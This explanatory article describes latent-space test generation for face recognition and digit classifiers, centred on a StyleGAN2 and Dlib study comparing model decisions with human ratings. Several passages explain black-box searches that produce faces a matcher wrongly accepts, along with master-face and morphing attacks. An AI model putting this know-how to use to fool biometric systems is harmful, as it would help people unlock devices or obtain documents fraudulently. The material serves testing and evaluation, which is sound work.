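# Generating hard test cases in a generative model's latent space to compare AI decisions with human judgement

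## Decision models, generators and latent space

One way to test AI systems that make decisions is to search a generative model's latent space for hard test cases. A generative model is a program that produces new images, sounds or other data resembling its training data. Its latent space is the set of all lists of numbers it accepts as input. A tester searches this space for images on which the system's answer is uncertain, then asks people the same question about the same images. Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024) developed the method for face recognition in *Exploring the Lands Between*, and software testers use similar methods on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes.

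A face-unlock system compares a stored picture of a phone's owner with the face in front of the camera. Suppose the two faces have the same eyes and jaw, but the second has a narrower nose and a slightly higher hairline. It is unclear whether they belong to the same person, but the system must still decide whether to unlock the phone. The developers' test data contains no such pair, because it consists of photographs of real people, most of whom look little like each other. The test therefore misses the faces on which the system's decision might differ from a human's.

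### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

The face-unlock system is a decision model, meaning the AI system under test. It turns an input into a score, and the score into a decision. Face recognition models commonly convert each photograph into a list of numbers, measure the distance between the two lists, and compare that distance with a threshold. In the software library that Mecke and colleagues used, the default threshold is 0.6, so a pair of photographs at distance 0.55 is classified as the same person and a pair at 0.65 as different people. (Other systems score similarity instead, and accept a pair when the score is high.) The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, which in this example is every pair of images at a distance of exactly 0.6.

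A classifier with many possible answers has a boundary too. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measure how near an image x lies to it by a margin:

margin(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

If a digit classifier gives an image of a 9 a confidence of 0.90 for "9" and 0.06 for "4", the margin is 0.84. If the confidences are 0.48 and 0.47, the margin is 0.01 and the image is almost on the decision boundary. When the margin is negative, the classifier has switched to a wrong answer.

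Ordinary test data provides little information about this region. The standard collection for face recognition is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 6,000 pairs of web photographs. For the model in *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Trainings Strategies* (2021), LFW pairs showing one person lay at an average distance of about 0.3, and pairs showing two people at about 1.0. Because this gap is so wide, the exact position of the threshold hardly affects the measured accuracy. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) used frontal photographs taken under tightly controlled conditions. On its similarity scale, thresholds of 0.755 and about 0.92 produced the same 24 false acceptances, all of them identical twins, and no false rejections. A developer therefore cannot use this data to choose between the two thresholds, although they give opposite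 answers for any future pair that scores 0.8 or 0.9.

Face recognition models are much less accurate on pairs of photographs chosen to be difficult. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, tested 15 models on several sets of pairs. Average accuracy was 99.79% on LFW, 82.81% on pairs chosen for very bright or very dark exposure, and 71.56% on pairs chosen to test identical twins. The two lower figures are not estimates of everyday error, because the researchers used a face recognition model to select difficult pairs. This selection accounts for the low scores, since every model scored above 99% on pairs drawn at random from the archive of police photographs that supplied the exposure set.

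Twins also show that an algorithm can have a far higher error rate on one kind of pair than on another. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of people who were not twins. At that threshold, most algorithms accepted one identical twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time, and the best did so almost half the time. In one experiment the paper reviews, 25 participants with unlimited viewing time told twins from repeat photographs of one person with 93% accuracy, but in another, a neural network beat nearly all the participants.

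Real photographs are of limited use for this kind of testing. Identical twins account for only three or four births in a thousand. *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* (2018) describes a set of 3,000 lookalike pairs that crowd workers had to pick out of LFW by hand. Other researchers had already traced the near-perfect scores on LFW to different-person pairs that were almost all easy to tell apart. Photographs also can't supply intermediate faces, such as one that is a quarter of the way from Anna's to Maria's.

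### How a generator turns numbers into images

A generator can produce that face. It is a model trained on real data that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a new image. If the list has only two numbers, the latent space is a flat sheet and each latent vector is a point on it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained such generators on handwritten digits and on faces. They laid a grid over the sheet and printed the image generated from each grid point at that point's position. *Least Square Variational Bayesian Autoencoder with Regularization* (2017) shows a two-number face space of the same design, in which the face gradually turns from left profile to right profile as one moves across the sheet. *Physics and Chemistry from Parsimonious Representations* (2023) illustrates how images of the same digit gather in one area even though the training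 used no labels.

We can colour each point of the digit sheet by the answer a classifier gives to its image. The decision boundaries are where two colours meet. If we colour a second copy of the sheet by the answers people give, the two maps will match over large areas and differ in strips, mostly near the boundaries. The method is a search for those strips.

Real generators need far more numbers. StyleGAN2, the face generator that Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, takes 512. It was trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and produces colour images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or more than three million brightness values. Picking those values at random would produce something like television static, whereas 512 random latent numbers usually give a face. Maryam and colleagues therefore search latent space rather than pixels,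 because it has fewer dimensions and the tester knows which distribution the numbers should come from.

Generator designs differ in how the latent vector enters them. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a small region of latent space, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from a point in that region. Training penalises poor reconstructions and regions that stray from a standard bell-curve distribution. The second penalty keeps the space continuous. After training, the decoder alone is used as the generator, and the encoder can find a latent vector for a real photograph.

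In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, turns random latent vectors into images, and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other improves both until the generated images look real. These images are often more realistic than those of a variational autoencoder, but training is less stable, and the generator may produce only a narrow range of images. StyleGAN2, a network of this type, first converts the random vector into a second vector of 512 numbers. This matters to testers because the features of a face are less entangled in the space of these second vectors, known as W.

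A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. The starting noise can serve as the latent vector only if the steps are not random. In the original version they are random, so the same starting noise can produce very different images. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced a variant in which each noise vector always gives the same image and a blend of two vectors gives a meaningful image in between. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), researchers also ran the process backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a real photograph. Blending may work less smoothly than in the other designs. *Latent Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which such noise carried little high-level meaning, so the content did not change smoothly from one image to another.

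### Steps, draws and paths

A face recognition test needs pairs of faces, so the tester starts with a generated face, called the base, and compares others with it. Let z be the base's latent vector. There are three simple ways to get a second face.

The tester can take a small step, z′ = z + δu, where u is a random direction and δ is the length of the step. The new face usually differs slightly from the old one, perhaps with a wider smile, different lighting or a pair of glasses. Longer steps change more, and at some point the face stops looking like the same person. No formula gives that point, so human raters have to judge it. In the face study, their agreement that the two images showed the same person fell steadily as the steps got longer.

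A new random draw gives a different person from the base because the latent space has so many dimensions. If each of the 512 numbers comes from a standard normal distribution, two random vectors lie about 32 units apart, give or take one or two, so a draw practically never lands close to the base. Distant vectors can still produce people who look alike by chance, as real strangers sometimes do.

Interpolation means walking from one face to the other in a straight line:

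z(t) = (1 − t) · z₁ + t · z₂, with t between 0 and 1

The generator produces the first face at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. At t = 0.25 it produces a face that is mostly the first, with some of the second mixed in. Each point on the path normally gives a complete and plausible face, rather than two photographs laid on top of each other. Somewhere on the path the decision model changes its answer from "same person" to "different person", and people also change theirs, possibly at a different point.

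All of this assumes that equal steps in latent space change the image by roughly equal amounts. To encourage this, Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 with a penalty that grows when a step of fixed size in the latent space W changes the image much more in some places or directions than in others. If the penalty worked perfectly, a straight line in latent space would give the shortest possible morph between two faces. Their measurements show that it works only partly, so a tester cannot assume that the midpoint between two faces in latent space looks halfway between them.

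One further move trades variety for realism. Truncation pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ greater than 0 and at most 1

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) reports that images become more typical and less varied as ψ decreases. Truncation can therefore help or hinder testing, because the odd faces it removes may be broken images or the cases worth testing.

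### How this differs from adversarial examples

Another way to make a model fail is to change an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Against AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, the average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stress in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

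Latent-space testing makes changes that people are meant to see, so the changed image cannot be assumed to keep the original's label. An adversarial example keeps its label because people cannot see the change. A panda is still a panda, and the researcher needs no one to confirm it. But a face that has moved a visible distance through latent space may have become a different person's, and there is no record to check because the person in the image does not exist. Human judgement therefore has to supply the standard for whether the model's decision is right.

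Merabishvili and colleagues make a similar distinction in software testing. Robustness testing changes an input without changing its meaning, while generalisation testing looks for new inputs that people still recognise as belonging to the task. They treat boundary testing, which looks for inputs where a classifier assigns similar confidence to two classes, as a form of generalisation testing. The techniques overlap, since a tester can also push a model's score towards a wrong answer by adjusting latent numbers, much as an attacker adjusts pixels, although the result is a different face instead of the same face with invisible noise.

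### The method in four steps

1. Generate. The tester draws latent vectors and turns them into images, which serve as the bases.
2. Select or search. From each base the tester derives further images. Small steps, random draws and interpolations at fixed distances require no access to the decision model. A search does: it queries the model again and again and keeps the latent vectors that bring the score closer to some target. Mimicry, a tool that *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses as a point of comparison, combines the two approaches. It blends latent vectors from different classes and tunes the weights of the blend until the image lies near the decision boundary.
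3. Ask the model and people. The decision model scores each case. Human raters see the same images and answer the same question, for instance whether two faces show one person.
4. Compare. For each pair the tester sets the model's decision beside the same-person rate, the share of raters who say that the two images show one person. A pair that the model accepts and most raters reject is a candidate false acceptance, and the reverse is a candidate false rejection.

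The third step limits the method to tasks where people's answers can serve as a standard, such as recognising faces, voices and ways of walking, which people do every day. Mecke and colleagues consider comparing fingerprints and reading medical scans less suitable, because few people ever compare fingerprints and reading a scan takes an expert. The first step requires a generator for the kind of input in question, and small changes in its latent vector must produce small changes in its output.

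## The face recognition study that set out the method

Mecke and colleagues carried out these four steps on 40 faces generated with StyleGAN2. They paired each face with 28 images, asked ten people about every pair, and scored each pair with Dlib, a face recognition model from the open-source library of the same name. They then ran three other models on the same pairs.

### Five kinds of sample

Each pair consists of a base image and a second image, which the researchers call a sample. They defined five kinds of sample by the answer they expected.

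- Genuine samples are exact copies of the base. They show whether participants are paying attention, and they fix the top of the similarity scale. They are also the only pairs for which "same person" is certainly right.
- Positive samples lie a short step from the base in a random direction. The researchers expected both people and the model to accept them as the same person. They used two directions for each base and three step lengths, labelled 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.
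- Negative samples are other random faces, which people and the model should both reject. To save work, the researchers put the bases into groups of four and used the other three in the group.
- Interpolation samples lie 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from the base to each negative sample. The researchers hoped that some would be false rejections, which people accept and the model does not.
- Optimized samples come out of a search. It starts at a negative sample and changes the latent vector until Dlib finds the new face close to the base. These samples should provoke false acceptances, because the search tries to satisfy the model and takes no account of people.

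Only the optimized samples require access to a decision model while the tester is making them, and the tester needs only the model's scores, not its internal workings. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, samples latent vectors around the current one and moves towards those that score best. Mecke and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds from each negative sample, or until the Dlib distance fell below 0.3. They planned to keep the first face below 0.5, the first below 0.4 and the first below 0.3 from each run. If a run never got that far, they kept the best face it had found.

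They could not search for false rejections in the same way. That search would have to find a face that people still took for the base as the model's distance grew, so it would need human ratings at every step, and people could rate the images only once they existed. They used interpolation instead. Because they searched much harder for false acceptances than for false rejections, the numbers they found of each cannot be compared.

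### From 40 faces to 11,200 ratings

Each base has one copy, six positive samples (two directions at three distances), three negative samples, nine interpolations (three faces at three points on the way) and nine optimized samples (three starting points with three targets):

1 + 6 + 3 + 9 + 9 = 28 pairs per base

28 pairs × 4 bases × 10 batches = 1,120 pairs

1,120 pairs × 10 raters = 11,200 ratings

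Each of the 100 participants rated the 112 pairs of one batch, which gives the same total. For every pair, they rated the similarity of the two faces from 0 to 100 and then decided whether the images showed the same person. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid study participants. They were 19 to 61 years old, with a mean age of 27.6, and came from every continent. The survey took about 20 minutes, which leaves less than 11 seconds per pair.

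Some faces appear in more than one of the 1,120 pairs. A face a quarter of the way from Anna to Maria is also three quarters of the way from Maria to Anna, so the same image appears in two pairs. A batch of 112 pairs contains 82 different faces, all derived from the same four bases. With only ten raters, the result for any single pair is also imprecise. If half of all people would call a pair the same person, a group of ten will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Averages over many pairs vary much less.

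### What people and Dlib decided

The table sets people's answers beside Dlib's. Dlib accepts a pair when its distance is below the default threshold of 0.6.

| Sample | Mean similarity rating | Same-person rate | Mean Dlib distance | Dlib acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (copy) | 98 | 98% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Positive, step 0.2 | 88 | 84% | 0.29 | 99% |
| Positive, step 0.4 | 71 | 53% | 0.43 | 88% |
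| Positive, step 0.6 | 58 | 34% | 0.52 | 72% |
| Interpolation, 25% | 73 | 59% | 0.42 | 88% |
| Interpolation, 50% | 31 | 13% | 0.67 | 35% |
| Interpolation, 75% | 15 | 2% | 0.76 | 7% |
| Negative (random other face) | 11 | 2% | 0.80 | 2% |
| Optimized, target 0.3 | 52 | 31% | 0.31 | 99% |
| Optimized, target 0.4 | 32 | 11% | 0.53 | 80% |
| Optimized, target 0.5 | 22 | 5% | 0.66 | 25% |
| All pairs | 44 | 29% | 0.53 | 58% |

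(The paper gives the longest positive step as 0.6 in its text and 0.5 in its results. The measured latent distance is three times that of the shortest step, so 0.6 must be right.)

People and Dlib both accept identical images as the same person, and both reject 98% of random other faces. People called identical images different people in about 2% of ratings, which gives a rough idea of how many answers were careless.

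Between these ends Dlib was more lenient than people. A quarter of the way to another face, it accepted 88% of the pairs, while people's same-person rate was 59%. At the halfway point the figures were 35% and 13%. The researchers designed the interpolations to produce false rejections, but at each of the three points Dlib accepted more pairs than people did. Over the whole dataset it accepted 58% of pairs, against a same-person rate of 29%. The optimized samples account for part of this gap, since the search selected for pairs that Dlib accepted. Without them the figures are 53% and 35%.

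Each halfway face appears twice, once beside each of its two parents, and on average only 13% of raters took it for the parent beside it, so most people apparently saw a third person. Over short distances, a step towards another person seems to have changed a face about as much as a step in a random direction. A positive step of 0.4 and an interpolation of 25% cover almost the same latent distance (38 and 34 on the paper's scale, which is different from the scale on which two random vectors lie 32 apart). Dlib accepted 88% of both kinds, and people's same-person rates were 53% and 59%.

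A developer could make Dlib less lenient by lowering the threshold. The documentation for *Face Recognition*, the Python library the researchers used for their search, recommends this when the program confuses people who look alike. A lower threshold would help with the interpolations, because their average distance rises steadily as people's agreement falls.

A stricter threshold would not help with the optimized samples. Those with a target of 0.3 have an average Dlib distance of 0.31, close to the average of 0.29 for the smallest positive changes, although people saw a large difference between the two groups. Any threshold strict enough to reject most of these optimized samples would also reject many of the smallest positive changes, which people rated as the same person 84% of the time.

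### The optimized samples

The search continued until Dlib gave a distance below 0.3, which almost guaranteed that Dlib would accept the optimized faces. Its 99% acceptance rate is therefore not an error rate. The researchers could not know in advance how often people would agree with Dlib, and people did so in 31% of ratings.

An average of 31% doesn't show how the raters' judgements varied between pairs. Perhaps a third of the pairs convinced everybody and the others nobody, or perhaps every pair divided the raters. But at most 75 of the 120 pairs with a target of 0.3 can have convinced at least half of their raters, because otherwise the average would have been higher. Dlib accepted all but about one of the 120, so for at least 44 pairs, Dlib accepted the two faces as one person and most of the raters did not.

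The search also made the faces look more like the base to people. People gave random other faces a similarity rating of 11, and gave the optimized faces that started from them a 52. The same-person rate rose from 2% to 31%. So the search found faces with a good deal of real resemblance to the base and did not just exploit a flaw in Dlib, although Dlib overrated the resemblance.

Optimized faces were farther from the base in latent space than random faces were, at an average of 227 units compared with 136. Those with a target of 0.3, the most successful ones, were the farthest away at 280. Among optimized faces, those farther from the base had a higher same-person rate, the reverse of the pattern in the rest of the data. In a space of 512 dimensions, almost every direction leads away from any given point, and the search rewarded only a low Dlib distance, so the longer it ran, the farther the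 faces moved from the base in latent space, even as they came to resemble it more.

Mecke and colleagues had expected the search to settle on such separate solutions instead of returning to the base. But latent vectors that far out may differ from those used to train the generator and produce odd faces. The survey covered similarity and identity, but not whether a face looked real.

The paper also reports in a footnote that, because of a programming error, the images selected for the targets 0.4 and 0.5 included some with worse distances than intended. Every face in the 0.5 group should have had a distance below 0.5, or close to it where a run fell short, but the table shows that the group's average was 0.66 and that Dlib rejected three quarters of its faces. These two groups make up 240 of the 360 optimized samples. The averages over all optimized samples (68% for Dlib, 16% for people) are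 therefore a poor measure of how well the search works, and the group with a target of 0.3 is a better one.

### Three other models

The researchers scored the same pairs with VGG-Face, FaceNet512 and OpenFace, each at its default threshold. These models took no part in the search.

| Sample | Same-person rate | Dlib | VGG-Face | FaceNet512 | OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, step 0.2 | 84% | 99% | 79% | 81% | 61% |
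| Positive, step 0.6 | 34% | 72% | 54% | 50% | 24% |
| Interpolation, 25% | 59% | 88% | 66% | 64% | 33% |
| Negative | 2% | 2% | 18% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimized, target 0.3 | 31% | 99% | 68% | 70% | 22% |
| All pairs | 29% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 22% |

OpenFace accepted the fewest pairs, probably because it is a worse model. Mecke and colleagues suggest that it is stricter, but a stricter model would also reject more strangers, and OpenFace accepted 7% of the random other faces while Dlib accepted only 2%. OpenFace's figures are low because it rejected faces that had hardly changed. The researchers ran all four models through the software package deepface. Its documentation, by Serengil and Ozpinar (2024), *deepface*, gives measured accuracies of 78.7% for OpenFace, 96.7% for VGG-Face, 96.8% for Dlib and 98.4% for FaceNet512. The original developers of OpenFace had reported 92.9%. According to the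 documentation, such gaps can arise because the package finds and crops faces in its own way and sometimes has to replace a model's original trained weights with a re-implementation.

Testers often have no access to the system under test and would have to run the search on a substitute, so it matters whether faces made to fool Dlib also fooled the other models. Mecke and colleagues draw no conclusion, because Dlib accepted more pairs overall than the other models did. But the table allows a rough comparison between the optimized faces and the longest positive steps, which were made without a search. The two had similar same-person rates (31% and 34%, respectively).

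If optimized faces had no special effect on a model, it should accept both groups about equally often. Dlib accepted 27 percentage points more of the optimized faces, FaceNet512 20 points more and VGG-Face 14 points more, while OpenFace accepted slightly fewer. Much of the effect therefore seems to carry over to two of the other three models, although the two groups of faces may differ in ways that the same-person rate does not capture.

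### How closely the scores follow people's answers

Unlike acceptance rates, correlations do not depend on where each model's threshold is set. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. A model's distance should be small when many people judge a pair to show the same person, so good agreement gives a value near −1. Across all pairs except the copies, the correlation between distance and the same-person rate was −0.77 for Dlib, −0.71 for FaceNet512, −0.63 for VGG-Face and −0.51 for OpenFace.

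For Dlib, the correlation between distance and people's answers was about −0.8 on positive samples and on interpolations, and −0.59 on optimized samples. It weakened to −0.33 on random other faces because nearly everyone rejected nearly all of those pairs, so people's answers hardly varied. The low figure therefore doesn't indicate that Dlib and people disagreed.

LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance that is not specific to faces, had the strongest correlation, at −0.81. It uses the internal features of general image networks to estimate how different two pictures look. Mecke and colleagues suggest that it may approximate face recognition, but that conclusion would be wrong for real photographs.

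Almost every pair that people accepted in this study consists of a generated image and a slightly altered version of it, usually with much the same pose, lighting and background. Two photographs of the same person taken on different days can differ in all of these, and the LPIPS distance between them would probably be large.

Most participants said they compared the eyes, hair, nose and mouth, or followed their intuition. To judge identity, they said they looked for details such as dimples, wrinkles and the shape of the nose, and some deliberately ignored hair and clothes.

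The researchers then tried to predict the similarity ratings from 37 automatically detected facial features. These explained 45% of the variation, and the most useful were related to age (bags under the eyes), face shape, and hair and makeup. Hair therefore seems to have influenced the similarity ratings, even though some participants discounted it when judging identity.

### Children, glasses and turned heads

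Mecke and colleagues ranked all image pairs by how much Dlib and people disagreed and looked at the extremes. The leading candidates for false acceptance were mostly optimized samples showing children. In the candidates for false rejection, people saw the same person in both images, but Dlib gave a large distance between them. These images differed in age, pose or accessories such as glasses.

The documentation of *Face Recognition* already warned that its model was trained on adults and easily mixes up children at the default threshold of 0.6, so the finding about children was not new. It still counts in favour of the method, which found a real flaw without being told to look for it.

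Other face recognition systems share Dlib's problem. In their presentation *State of the Art in Biometrics*, Grother, Ngan and Watson report more false matches among the very young and the old. They also quote Apple's warning that Face ID is more likely to confuse children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. The false rejections fit a known pattern too, since the presentation attributes failures to match images of the same person to changes in appearance, such as ageing, hairstyle and cosmetics.

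The evidence within the study is weaker than this agreement suggests. The researchers inspected the top-ranked pairs by eye but did not count how many of the 40 bases were children or compare error rates between children and adults. One child among the bases supplies nine optimized samples, so a few bases could fill much of the list. The paper is also inconsistent about where the candidates for false rejection came from, since the results section lists negative and interpolation samples but the discussion lists positive and interpolation samples. Only 2% of ratings accepted a negative sample, so few of those pairs can have been candidates.

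### A problem with the disagreement score

The ranking itself has a flaw. For each pair the researchers compared the same-person rate with the "inverted" Dlib distance, and they give no formula. If inverting means subtracting the distance from 1, the score is:

disagreement = (1 − Dlib distance) − same-person rate

A high positive score marks a candidate for false acceptance, and a low negative score marks a candidate for false rejection. However, the two terms measure different things. A same-person rate of 50% means the raters are evenly split, but a distance of 0.5 is a clear acceptance. Four invented pairs illustrate this.

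| Pair | Dlib distance | Dlib's decision | Same-person rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | same person | 100% | −0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | different people | 70% | −0.40 |
| C | 0.80 | different people | 0% | 0.20 |
| D | 0.30 | same person | 0% | 0.70 |

Dlib and all ten raters classify pair A as one person. Yet A ranks above pair B as a candidate for false rejection, even though Dlib rejects B and most people accept it. Pair C gets a positive score although there is no disagreement about it.

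The false acceptances on the list are more reliable than the false rejections. A score above 0.5 can only come from a pair that Dlib accepts and most raters reject. An optimized face with a distance of 0.3 scores above 0.5 whenever fewer than 20% of raters accept it, so the finding about children probably holds. For false rejections, only a score below −0.6 guarantees that Dlib rejected the pair. Some of the pairs with glasses or a turned head may be like pair A, where the change raised the distance but did not alter Dlib's decision.

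A tester can avoid the problem by keeping only the pairs on which the model's decision differs from the majority's and ranking those. Mecke and colleagues said they would publish the images, latent vectors and ratings, which is all this reanalysis requires.

Even a perfect ranking would yield only candidate false acceptances, because a generated face has no true identity to check a match against. Here, "false acceptance" means that the system accepts a match most raters reject. This definition leaves open whether the raters' judgement is the right standard.

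### Where face recognition stands now

The four models were old when the study appeared. VGG-Face and FaceNet date from 2015, OpenFace from 2016 and Dlib's face model from 2017. Face recognition has improved a lot since then, as ongoing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show. NIST runs developers' algorithms on large collections of real photographs that the developers cannot see. It sets the threshold so that the false match rate, the share of pairs showing two different people that an algorithm accepts, is tiny. Then it measures the false non-match rate, the share of pairs showing one person that the algorithm rejects.

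*NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025) lists the use of old algorithms as a separate risk. At a false match rate of one in a million, false non-matches fell from 28% to less than 0.2%. According to the earlier presentation by Grother and colleagues, these results are from a single company, Rank One Computing, between 2017 and 2023.

Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports the latest figures, from October and November 2026. The best algorithms wrongly rejected 0.14% of travellers when comparing visa photographs with pictures taken at a border, at a setting that allowed one false match in a million. For police photographs, the lowest rate of wrong rejections was 0.20%, at the looser setting of one false match in 100,000.

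Pictures from self-service kiosks, where people may not face the camera, are much harder, and the leading algorithm in the November report rejected 3.72%. (Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), an article on the September results, gives 0.53% for one other algorithm and close to 4% for the rest of the leaders.) For comparison, Dlib at its default threshold accepted 2% of the random pairs in the face study. That is 20,000 times the rate of one in a million, but only two or three pairs out of 120.

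Modern algorithms may fail less often on the kinds of case that the study found, because they cope better with changes in a person's appearance. Grother and colleagues compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but two from 2021 and 2022 matched them easily.

False matches between people who look alike have been harder to reduce. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they arise mainly from similar anatomy and occur even in flawless photographs, so better cameras do not remove them. Grother and colleagues found that an algorithm's false match rate can differ by a factor of a thousand between demographic groups. In the September 2026 results, women had the higher disparity for 98.8% of the algorithms, and people aged 65 to 99 were the worst-affected age group for 98.2%. There is less evidence about children, and in April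 2025 Grother still listed ageing in people under 18 among the subjects for future tests.

Intermediate faces also remain a practical problem. In a technique called morphing, criminals blend two people's photographs into one and use it to apply for a passport that both people can travel on. According to Grother and colleagues, every modern algorithm that NIST had tested by 2024 was vulnerable to such pictures, and authorities across the European Union had reported more than 1,000 cases. Like the study's interpolation samples, a morph is intermediate between two people's faces, and some forgers' tools use the same type of generator as the study.

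### Limits and proposed uses

Mecke and colleagues limit their empirical claims to face recognition and caution that other raters and models might give different results. They also point out that the generator's own biases can distort the test. If these match the decision model's biases, the search may never produce the faces that would expose a flaw. For example, if both models were trained on few pictures of old people, the generator would rarely produce an old face, and the test would miss the decision model's weakness there. Human raters can reveal some distortions in the images they see, but they cannot rate faces that the generator never produces.

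The researchers chose faces partly because people are very good at recognising them. But people are best at recognising familiar faces, and every face in the study was a stranger's. Grother and colleagues describe people's ability to compare photographs of strangers as variable and poor.

For future tests, Mecke and colleagues propose adding deliberate edits, such as glasses or a change of age, because changes like these produced the largest apparent false rejections. A tester who suspects a particular cause, such as lighting, could vary only that factor. They also suggest that developers use the rated images to improve their models.

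The study's most unusual proposal is a settings page for phone owners. The page could show owners a face other than their own that would unlock their phone, or show how glasses would affect recognition. They could then judge whether the model is too lenient and adjust the threshold, without a panel of raters. The page might also show how closely each available model's decisions match people's judgements, alongside the usual accuracy figures.

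The study did not test any of this with users. All its base faces were generated, so a product would first have to find a latent vector that reproduces the owner's face well. It would also have to keep the results private, since a thief could use a picture of a face that unlocks someone's phone.

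## How hard cases are defined and searched for

In the face study, the search aimed only to lower the distance that Dlib measured between a new face and the base. Other tools search for a wrong label, a tie between two classes, or any change of answer. Each aim defines "hard" differently, and an image that is hard in one sense can be easy in all the others.

### Five meanings of "hard"

An input can be hard for any of these reasons:

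- The decision model is near its boundary, so its two leading answers have similar scores.
- The model contradicts the label of the starting image.
- The model contradicts most people.
- Two models contradict each other.
- People are split.

Suppose a tester starts with a handwritten 4 and moves away from it in several latent directions, some of which close the gap at the top until the digit resembles a 9. The table shows six invented results, each labelled by two classifiers and 20 people. The first classifier is the one being tested.

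| Version | Tested classifier | Second classifier | Raters answering "4" | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (0.51, against 0.47 for 9) | 4 | 20 of 20 | The model is near its boundary |
| B | 9 (0.95) | 9 | 1 of 20 | The model contradicts the starting label |
| C | 4 (0.94) | 4 | 2 of 20 | The model contradicts people |
| D | 4 (0.97) | 9 | 20 of 20 | Two models contradict each other |
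| E | 4 (0.97) | 4 | 10 of 20 | People are split |
| F | 9 (0.90) | 4 | 19 of 20 | The model contradicts the starting label, people and the second model |

A tester who trusted the starting label would report version B as a classifier error, even though the digit has become a 9 and the classifier is right. They would also miss version C, which the classifier still labels a 4 but nearly everyone reads as a 9. Dlib's false acceptances resemble version C because Dlib still matched a face to the base after most people had begun to see a different person.

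Version F is the clearest failure because almost everyone still reads the digit as a 4, while the classifier is confident that it is a 9. A search that rewards changed answers finds both B and F, and only human raters can tell them apart.

### Searching with scores alone

Every search repeatedly turns latent vectors into images, obtains the decision model's output for each image, and uses the results to choose the next vectors. If the search needs only scores, the tester can run it on a system whose inner workings are secret.

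CMA-ES, the algorithm behind the optimized faces, keeps a current best guess m and draws a group of new latent vectors around it:

z = m + σ · y, with y drawn from a bell-curve distribution of shape C

The number σ sets how far the new vectors spread, and Mecke and colleagues started it at 1. The algorithm ranks the new vectors by their Dlib distance from the base and moves m towards the best ones. It also adjusts σ and stretches C along directions that have led to improvement. Only the ranking matters, so three faces at distances of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.58 have the same effect as three at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

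The same loop serves other purposes if the tester changes the score. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) describes a search for one generated face that matches many people's stored pictures. The search scores each candidate by its average match with all the stored pictures.

CMA-ES estimates the shape C poorly in large latent spaces. For 512 numbers, C has 131,328 separate entries. At the default setting of the software package that Mecke and colleagues used, each round tests 22 vectors, so 100 rounds test about 2,200, which is far too few to estimate that many entries well. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports that LM-MA-ES, a relative of CMA-ES that stores only a few useful directions, gave better results in such a space.

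Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm instead, which breeds new latent vectors from the most successful old ones. Its search objective, which they call fitness, is the margin between the expected class and its strongest rival, and the search tries to make it as low as possible. Suppose the starting image is a 9, and the classifier gives it a confidence of 0.70 for "9" and 0.20 for "4". Some rounds later, a descendant of that image gets 0.45 for "9" and 0.48 for "4":

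0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

0.45 − 0.48 = −0.03

The negative value means that the classifier now answers "4", and it ends the search. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Start from a latent vector whose image the classifier labels correctly, and add random noise to make 25 variants.
2. Generate the 25 images and calculate their fitness.
3. If any fitness is negative, return that image and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.
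5. Breed 15 new vectors from those ten and go back to step 2, for at most 250 rounds.

Breeding combines three operations. Crossover cuts two parent vectors at the same random point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. If the parents are (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 1.5) and (0.9, 0.3, −0.4, 0.1) and the cut falls in the middle, the child is (0.2, −1.1, −0.4, 0.1). Mutation then adds random noise to every number:

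z′ = z + δ · ε, with each number in ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

The step size δ doubles after every round that brings no improvement and returns to its original value after a round that does. After ten rounds in a row without improvement, the step is 1,024 times its original length. Finally, clamping sets any number outside the range seen in the generator's training to the nearest edge of that range. If the range is −3 to 3, a value of 3.4 becomes 3.

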